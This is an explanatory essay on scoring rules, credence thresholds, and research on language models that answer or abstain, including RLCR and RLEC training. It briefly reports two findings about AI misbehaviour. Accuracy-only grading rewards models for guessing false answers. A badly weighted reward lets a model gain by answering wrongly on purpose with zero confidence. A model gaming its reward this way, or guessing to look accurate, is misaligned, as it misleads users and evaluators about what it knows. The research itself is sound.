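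The logarithmic weights are largest near 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues show that they are uniform on the log-odds scale, where thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 carry slightly more total weight than those between 0.5 and 0.9. A reasoner that accepts a false claim at every threshold therefore receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, but a Brier penalty of 1.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weights as a forecast of the decisions one will face. The weight at a threshold combines the chance of facing a decision there with the expected stakes. Somebody who will be offered a $2 bet at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2 should use the Brier score. Training a language model on random thresholds relies on the same idea. For a homeowner considering fire insurance, the difference between a credence of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 matters a great deal,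 but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million does not, because at either of those the homeowner is practically certain that the house will not burn down.

Some users need only part of the range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues discuss a complaint by medical statisticians that the Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would consider. For a decision about a lymph node biopsy, the relevant thresholds might run from 5% to 20%. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging the losses over that range alone. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 then get the same score, since both lead to a biopsy at every relevant threshold.

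Accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right, is the extreme case because it puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three, including the machine-learning conference ICML. Proper scoring rules were rare.

### When no single number fits

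A switching point exists only if acceptances are nested, meaning that a reasoner who accepts a claim at one threshold also accepts it at every lower one. Language models sometimes violate this. Suppose the assistant accepts the museum claim below 0.6 and between 0.7 and 0.8, but not between 0.6 and 0.7. It accepts at 70% of thresholds, like an assistant that switches at 0.7. Both earn the same total for a true claim, but the deductions for accepting add up to 0.255 for the first assistant and 0.245 for the second. The first would therefore score 0.01 higher, whether or not the museum opens, if it accepted between 0.6 and 0.7 instead of between 0.7 and 0.8. This gives it a reason to nest its acceptances, though it may not do so.

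The reasoner's beliefs must also stay the same while the stakes vary. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether someone accepts a bet depends on the degree of belief they would have once offered it, not on their present degree of belief. If a stranger offers nine to one that the museum is shut, the assistant may suspect that the stranger has just been there. A high penalty might also prompt it to check the website before answering. Its acceptance at 0.6 and its refusal at 0.95 would then rest on different evidence, so combining them would not give its credence at any one time.

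Levinstein's version of the theorem also requires that neither the decision nor the credence affects the outcome. If the museum opens specially for coach parties, booking a coach makes the claim more likely to be true. An observer who sees the booking then learns the assistant's credence that the museum will open if the assistant books, which can be higher than its credence that the museum opens on Mondays.

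Actual reasoners face only finitely many thresholds, and k thresholds let an observer distinguish only k + 1 levels of confidence. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for example, separate four levels, so credences of 0.76 and 0.89 lead to the same three decisions. Levinstein shows that the resulting score is only weakly proper. An honest report never has a worse expected score than a misreport, but any other report in the same interval does equally well.

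### Making the numbers add up

The switching points an observer finds for different claims may break the laws of probability. For example, the assistant might accept "the museum is open on Mondays" at every threshold below 0.8 and "the museum is closed on Mondays" at every threshold below 0.4. Each policy is nested, but the two switching points sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

Showing that this is a mistake requires considering the two claims together. The assistant accepts the first claim at 0.75 and the second at 0.35. If the museum opens, the assistant gains 0.25 on the first claim and loses 0.35 on the second. If the museum is closed, it loses 0.75 on the first and gains 0.65 on the second, so it loses 0.1 overall in either case. The argument relies on two assumptions that don't follow from nesting: that payoffs on different claims can be added, and that a reasoner should not accept a set of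 bets that is certain to lose.

The same fault shows up in the Brier score. Replacing 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the sum of the two penalties by 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.18 if the museum opens and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. De Finetti showed that a betting argument and a scoring argument of this kind lead to the same requirement of coherence, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recall in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. They also give conditions under which other strictly proper scores can replace the Brier score. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extends a related theorem to scores that are not sums over separate claims.

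The choice of score matters. Levinstein gives an example in which the penalty is the plain gap between credence and truth. Someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total penalty of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person with a credence of 0 in each has a total penalty of only 1, even though one of the colours is certain to be drawn. The plain gap is not a proper score, so no weighting of thresholds produces it. A defender of additivity can therefore use the theorem about thresholds to exclude this score.

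A long record can also expose incoherence. If the assistant treats many yes-or-no claims as it treats the museum claim, the share of those claims that are true and the share of their negations that are true must sum to 1, so they can't be 0.8 and 0.4.

### How finely to grade

If k thresholds separate only k + 1 levels, the number of levels a reasoner can use matters in practice. Vague language can do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and measures how much accuracy forecasts of world politics lose when they are made coarser.

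Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. They did this separately with two bins, to represent phrases like "we assess", with three, to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and with seven, to represent a vocabulary running from "remote" to "almost certain". They then calculated the percentage by which the rounding changed the Brier score on each question, where a higher score is worse. The table gives the mean increase across questions, with the median in brackets.

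| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |

The largest percentage increases are partly due to how good the original scores were. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, the expected Brier penalty is about 0.020. With two bins, the forecast moves to 25%, the middle of the lower bin, which adds 0.053 to the penalty, an increase of 270%. With seven bins, the forecast moves to about 7%, and the penalty rises by only 13%.

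Two bins correspond to one threshold and seven bins to six, so for most of these forecasters a policy with six thresholds would have preserved nearly all the accuracy in their numbers, while a single threshold would have lost a good deal of it. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged 6.1 across questions, and 11.3 for individual superforecasters. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability tended to make finer useful distinctions, as did those who worked in a team, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. For forecasts below 15%, rounding to seven bins slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, which suggests that some of them had been overconfident.

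Everyone in the study gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study does not show how well people would do if they reasoned with verdicts from the start. It also uses the Brier score, which gives every threshold equal weight. A user whose only threshold falls on the edge of a bin loses nothing by rounding, but an insurer whose decisions depend on small probabilities might need many levels below 1%.

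### Having a credence or acting as if

Suppose an engineer builds an assistant with a separate rule for each range of thresholds. Below 0.5, it accepts a museum's opening hours if they are listed in any guidebook. From 0.5 to 0.8, it also requires the museum's website to list the same hours. Above 0.8, it requires a member of staff to confirm them by telephone. If the guidebook and the website match and nobody has telephoned, the assistant accepts the hours at every threshold below 0.8 and at none above. No part of the program calculates a probability. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has a credence of 0.8 or only behaves as if it did.

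De Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting behaviour, and on his account the assistant has the credence. Jeffrey treated betting behaviour as a way to measure degrees of belief, which means it can mismeasure them. Others, including Ramsey and David Lewis, define credences by their connection with preferences and their role in decisions generally. On this functional account, the assistant has a credence of 0.8 only if that number describes its answers about the claim and also helps to explain its other choices, such as whether to book a tour that needs both the museum and the café next door to be open.

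Critics of the betting account raise the problem of interference, which is that offering a bet can change the belief it is supposed to reveal. Another difficulty is that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. A person who did not care about any outcome would have no reason to accept one bet and refuse another, but could still think rain more likely than snow. Accounts based on preferences face the same difficulty. Some philosophers conclude that every attempt to define degrees of belief through bets or preferences fails. They treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, justified by the theory of rational belief and decision built on it. For them, a switching point of 0.8 is at most evidence of a credence, and in the assistant's case it may simply reflect where the engineer chose to change the rules.

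The objection about desires is weaker for software, because the designer can specify the payoffs. Specifying them does not settle whether 0.8 is the assistant's degree of belief or only a summary of its rules, but an evaluator can test the assistant's calibration without knowing which it is.

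## Language models that answer or abstain

A prompt can tell a language model how its answers will be scored, for instance "a wrong answer loses three points and abstaining scores zero". If a model followed such instructions at every threshold, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a particular threshold for each answer, and an evaluator could work out its confidence from its choices alone. In 2026 several research groups tested whether models follow a threshold given in the prompt, and whether training can make them do so.

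### Why models guess

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) why this rewards guessing. Whatever a model's beliefs, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. A wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. The earlier figure of 0.5 for accuracy applies to a classifier that must choose between yes and no. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its scale may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

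The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Of two OpenAI models, o4-mini got 20.6% of them right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. But if a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one point and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. Under that rule, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

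When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, it answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction. If its other answers stayed the same, the extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for those it had given without that instruction. It had been abstaining on questions it was less likely to get right, and grading on accuracy alone had penalised it for doing so.

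Initial training on text also encourages guessing. A model that predicts text well puts a date after "was born on", whether or not the person's birthday appeared in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a model whose text probabilities are calibrated in a weak sense must give false answers at roughly the rate at which those facts appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that avoids these errors by abstaining has to depart from the calibration it learned in initial training.

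### Stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state how errors and abstentions are scored. The rubric can set a penalty of L for each error or, equivalently, give partial credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining. With partial credit, a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty scheme's scores of 1, 0 and −L. A student should therefore guess equally often on an exam that gives 75% credit for a blank and on one that deducts three points for an error.

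In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more at each higher threshold. All four scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, at 0.5 but below zero at 0.75 and 0.9. A negative score at 0.75 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, so none of the four met the first condition of calibrated acceptance at 0.75 or 0.9.

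The experiment mainly tested which kind of grading would encourage developers to adopt a remedy for false answers. The remedy was a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows accuracy when the prompt stated no rule and the score when it stated a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy with check | Score at 0.5 | Score with check |
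|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the open rubric, so a developer judged on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than open rubrics.

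### Abstaining more without following the threshold

The wording of a prompt can make a model abstain more even if the model ignores the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold in 12 checkpoints of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from three stages of post-training in each of four model families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked them short factual questions under the open rubric, with and without an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

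| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule and kept the same beliefs would abstain at least as often at a higher threshold. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without naming a threshold produced 55%.

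Moon also checked whether decisions were nested, meaning that a model never answered a question at a high threshold if it had declined the same question at a lower one. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this condition on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%, so on those questions there was no single threshold at which the model switched from answering to abstaining. Some of the reversals may be noise, and the experiment could not rule out that reading a different threshold itself changes a model's confidence.

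With the line, reversals were much rarer, but mostly because the models declined almost every question. The released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5. When Moon made it answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right. That is below 50%, so these abstentions satisfy the second condition of calibrated acceptance, even though the model could answer about 150 of the questions correctly.

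A model could fail because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy or doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To test the comparison alone, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and withholds it when t is 0.9. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers, with no question or answer.

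Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, with 0.46 and 0.31. But with the abstention line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on actual questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could partly use a probability supplied in the prompt, but this ability hardly affected their decisions about their own answers. A model can also score well without complying with the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored higher than constant abstention would under the open rubric, yet it abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions at the three thresholds.

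### Does confidence drive abstention?

A model that ignores the stated threshold may still abstain when its own confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for this behavior in four models, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice. They first asked the questions with no option to abstain and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. They then asked the original questions again, with abstention as a fifth option and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

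GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, up from 63.7% on the full set. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

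To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and separately over 25 where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In their statistical analysis, two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and about a quarter came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

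This is good evidence that a graded internal quantity controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the quantity is the model's confidence that its answer is right. The two sets of questions differed in how close the model was to abstaining, so the added activity may have included a tendency to abstain as well as a level of confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings were only loosely correlated with the probabilities from the first round and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma, a linear function of the activations just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings. A model that outputs only an answer or an abstention can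 thus store graded information about its confidence.

The last part of the experiment stated a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. All four models abstained more as it rose, but most departed from the rule. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. For a model that followed the instruction, this threshold would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%. At a threshold of 10% it needed about 60% confidence to be more likely to answer than not, which fits a figure that Moon quotes from this experiment: GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek's model and 0.66 for Gemma, where 1 would mean that the model gave its confidence and the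 threshold equal weight. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

A fuller prompt can help a model choose which answers to withhold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state a confidence, told them the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess to grade what the model had withheld. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers but only 19% of its right ones on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than the payoffs and stated confidence alone.

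The models still did not follow the threshold implied by the scoring. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the probability of being right was above 0.7. But only 64.5% of the answers that GPT-5 mini gave were right. In a further test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, which moves the threshold to about 0.994. The share of given answers that were false went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%, although with that reward even a right answer scores less than abstaining.

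### A threshold outside the model

If a model holds usable information about its accuracy but does not apply the threshold, a separate program can apply it. Moon tested a simple version:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and keep its answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask the model whether that answer is correct, and read the probability that it gives to the option meaning "correct". Researchers call this P(True).
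3. Use questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a frequency of being right that never falls as P(True) rises.
4. Show the answer if the result is above t, and abstain otherwise.

Here a program applies the Lockean rule to a probability that it calculates from the model's self-assessment. Raising the threshold cannot increase coverage, because any answer that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.5. The table compares the external threshold with the prompt with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The score is the payoff per question when a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

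| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

At 0.5 the external threshold did better for every checkpoint. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as constant abstention. Answering exactly the questions the model would get right would have scored 0.237 at 0.5, so P(True) captured well under half of the possible gain. When both methods answered equally many questions, P(True) was not clearly better than the "I abstain" line at choosing among answers. Its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

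These results used questions with known answers from the same datasets as the test questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored below constant abstention. Fewer than 75% of its answers were therefore right, so a P(True) that corresponded to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA corresponded to lower accuracy on PopQA. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program abstained too often but still scored above constant abstention at t = 0.5. P(True) without conversion scored about 0.10 below constant abstention at t = 0.75.

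An operator therefore needs graded examples of the kind of question users will ask. For the released OLMo 3, 100 examples were too few to beat always abstaining at 0.75, but 200 were enough. The external threshold controls how often the system answers, but whether those answers are right often enough depends on how well the examples match users' questions.

### Training a model to state its confidence

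In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a grader scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Damani and colleagues used this to teach calibration in a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model gives an answer and a stated confidence c. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

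or one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty. This is twice the total payoff from accepting the answer at every threshold below c, so rewarding a stated confidence in this way is equivalent to rewarding a full set of threshold decisions.

The reward must include the point for being right, because under the Brier penalty alone a model can earn the best possible reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared rewards of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

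A less obvious failure occurs if the penalty is too large compared with the point for being right. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right and it reports p honestly. Its expected Brier penalty is p × (1 − p), so under RLCR it expects

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

This is always positive and rises with p, so the model gains by finding better answers. If the Brier penalty counts double, the model expects

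p − 2 × p × (1 − p) = p × (2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On those questions it does better to answer wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0.

Tan and colleagues observed this on the reading test HotpotQA after removing some of its source texts. Compared with training on correctness alone, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With RLCR's reward, accuracy was 63% and 20%. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to about zero on one set of mathematics problems and made almost no difference on another.

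They also prove that if a reward gives each threshold a non-negative weight, a model can never gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The weights affect whether a model tends to overstate or understate its confidence. Overstating a credence loses reward at the thresholds just above it, and understating it loses reward at the thresholds just below. If the weights fall as the threshold rises, overstating therefore loses less reward than understating by the same amount. RLCR weights all thresholds equally, so it penalises both errors equally. In most of the experiments, rewards that penalised overstatement less produced more overconfident models, and training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident of all. The models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.

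### Training a model to obey a threshold

Another approach puts the threshold t in the prompt and rewards the decision to answer or abstain. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a random threshold for each question and the open-rubric payoffs (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer). The trained model behaved almost identically at every threshold. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that one model lacks the capacity to learn a policy for each.

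He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

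| Quantity | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Average reward in the group | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Wrong answer's reward minus the average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Result after dividing | −1.73 | −1.73 |

A wrong answer should count nine times as heavily at t = 0.9 as at 0.5, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so dividing by it removes the difference. The same happens in any group with only two distinct rewards, because the result then depends only on how many replies received each. If all replies in a group earn the same reward, the group gives no signal. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions retain information about the threshold. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

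RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), proposed by He and colleagues, still subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The large penalties on high-threshold questions can then dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, the rewards are the payoffs that define calibrated acceptance. With b fixed at 1 throughout training, the model did not learn to distinguish thresholds. It did learn to with b fixed at 0, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

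They trained two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and reading questions with thresholds up to 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% specified in the prompt.

For comparison, He and colleagues trained the same models with RLCR and had a program accept an answer whenever the model's stated confidence was at least a threshold t, using ten values of t from 0 to 0.9. Overconfidence in the table is the amount by which accuracy fell short of the threshold, averaged over the ten thresholds and counted as zero where accuracy exceeded the threshold. The score is the average payoff per question. Both measures pool the questions from all the benchmarks.

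| Model | Training | Overconfidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Correctness only | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 0.001 | 0.261 |

At 4B, RLEC has lower overconfidence but also a lower score. RLCR's figure of 0.090 may reflect caution rather than overconfidence. The measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that meets every threshold up to 0.8 and declines every question at 0.9 gets 0.9 / 10 = 0.090. RLCR has exactly this value overall and on four of the eight benchmarks, which suggests that the 4B model hardly ever stated a confidence of 0.9 or more.

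At 30B, RLEC does better than RLCR on both measures. Almost all of its advantage in score comes from HotpotQA and two tests of factual knowledge, while RLCR is slightly ahead on most of the mathematics and science benchmarks. On the two knowledge tests, both methods still score lower than a model that always abstains. When the two methods answer the same share of questions, their error rates are similar, so RLEC's gain seems to come more from answering the right number of questions than from better judgement about which ones to answer. He and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

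RLEC also gives finer control. The RLCR prompt did not limit the number of decimal places, but the trained model stated only confidences that were multiples of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 produce the same decisions. He and colleagues tested RLEC on problems from the AIME mathematics competition at threshold intervals of 0.01, sampling 1,024 replies at each threshold. Abstention rose steadily, apart from small reversals that they attribute to sampling noise, and continued to rise up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. At low thresholds, abstaining removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. These results are averages over many random replies, so the smooth curve does not show that the decisions on each problem are nested.

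A trained policy may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of the correct decision at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower threshold it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both versions answered about 93% of questions at 0.75. He and colleagues tested RLEC with the same instructions they had used in training, so a change of wording might also undo what it learned.

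## Error-rate guarantees without credences

Moon's external threshold gave every answer a probability, but statisticians have procedures that control the error rate without giving a probability to any single claim. These procedures are the strongest technical evidence that expressing uncertainty reliably does not require credences. Hypothesis tests and confidence intervals are the classical examples, and conformal prediction applies the same idea to machine learning.

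### Rules of behaviour

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for testing rules whose users would seldom be wrong in the long run. They set aside whether a test can show that a particular hypothesis is true. Neyman later named this approach "inductive behavior". In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), he argues that research ends in a decision to act, and that no universal formula can determine how strongly scientists should believe a hypothesis.

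One of Neyman's examples is the statistician Ronald Fisher's analysis of mouse-breeding data. Fisher calculated that if four kinds of mating produced coat colours in the same proportions, differences as large as those in the data would arise less than 1% of the time. He concluded that the differences were not due to chance. Neyman replies that this does not follow, because equal proportions would still produce such differences in about one experiment in a hundred. In his view, Fisher took a "calculated risk" and decided to act as if the proportions differed, perhaps until new experiments suggested otherwise. Fisher had accepted a claim, and the 1% was a property of his rule for accepting such claims.

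Neyman compares rules by listing how often each would lead to each action in every possible state of the world. For a polio vaccine, this means asking how often a rule would lead to mass vaccination when the vaccine is toxic, and how often it would lead to abandoning a vaccine that protects 95% of children. The user then picks a rule according to how serious each error would be. Relaxing the permitted rate of false alarms from 1% to 5% can raise the chance of detecting a real effect from below 50% to 80%, so a stricter rule is not always better.

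He also observes that people sometimes act against their beliefs. He is firmly convinced that his flight will not end in an accident, yet he buys insurance. The example shows that outright conviction does not settle what to do, but a defender of credences can explain the purchase just as well by multiplying a small credence in an accident by a large loss.

A test's error rates do not make its acceptances calibrated. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs with a rule that accepts 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't.

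| | 100 drugs work | 500 drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and works | 80 | 400 |
| Accepted, but useless | 45 | 25 |
| Share of accepted drugs that work | 64% | 94% |

The rule is the same in both columns, but its acceptances are calibrated at t = 0.9 only in the second. To predict what share of its acceptances will be correct, the laboratory needs to know how many of the drugs work. Neyman allowed such a base rate when the problem supplies one, but he objected to statisticians who invent one and impose it on their readers.

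A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, whatever that value is. A scientist who asserts after every study that the true value lies in the interval will be right about 95% of the time, even without knowing how the true values vary from study to study. Neyman first used the term "inductive behavior" in 1937 to help explain these intervals.

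### The case at hand

A visitor asking about one museum may not care how often a method succeeds with others. Suppose the assistant's method gives the right answer for 95% of museums, and the visitor can see scaffolding across the entrance of this one. The 95% still describes the method, but she would be unwise to rely on that figure for this museum.

*Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (Mayo 2018) recounts how philosophers pressed this objection. In 1965 Ian Hacking read Neyman and Pearson as holding that there is "no alternative to certainty and ignorance", a criticism he retracted in 1980. Isaac Levi replied that Neyman and Pearson do allow intermediate positions when a problem has legitimate prior probabilities. But he complained that they treat tests as routines for selecting policies, and he saw no reason why a rational agent must always judge by the long run or prefer routine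 to deliberation.

Mayo thinks critics took the 1933 passage out of context. Neyman and Pearson were discussing whether the stars in a group such as the Pleiades are close together by chance. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had pointed out that one could measure closeness in many ways, and that any group of stars looks improbable in some respect if one chooses the measure after looking. A low probability is therefore poor evidence unless the scientist fixed the test beforehand and knows how often it would mislead. On this reading, error rates do bear on the particular claim, because they describe how well the test could have exposed a mistake. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) develops this into an account of inference that uses error rates to ensure that only hypotheses that have passed severe tests count as warranted.

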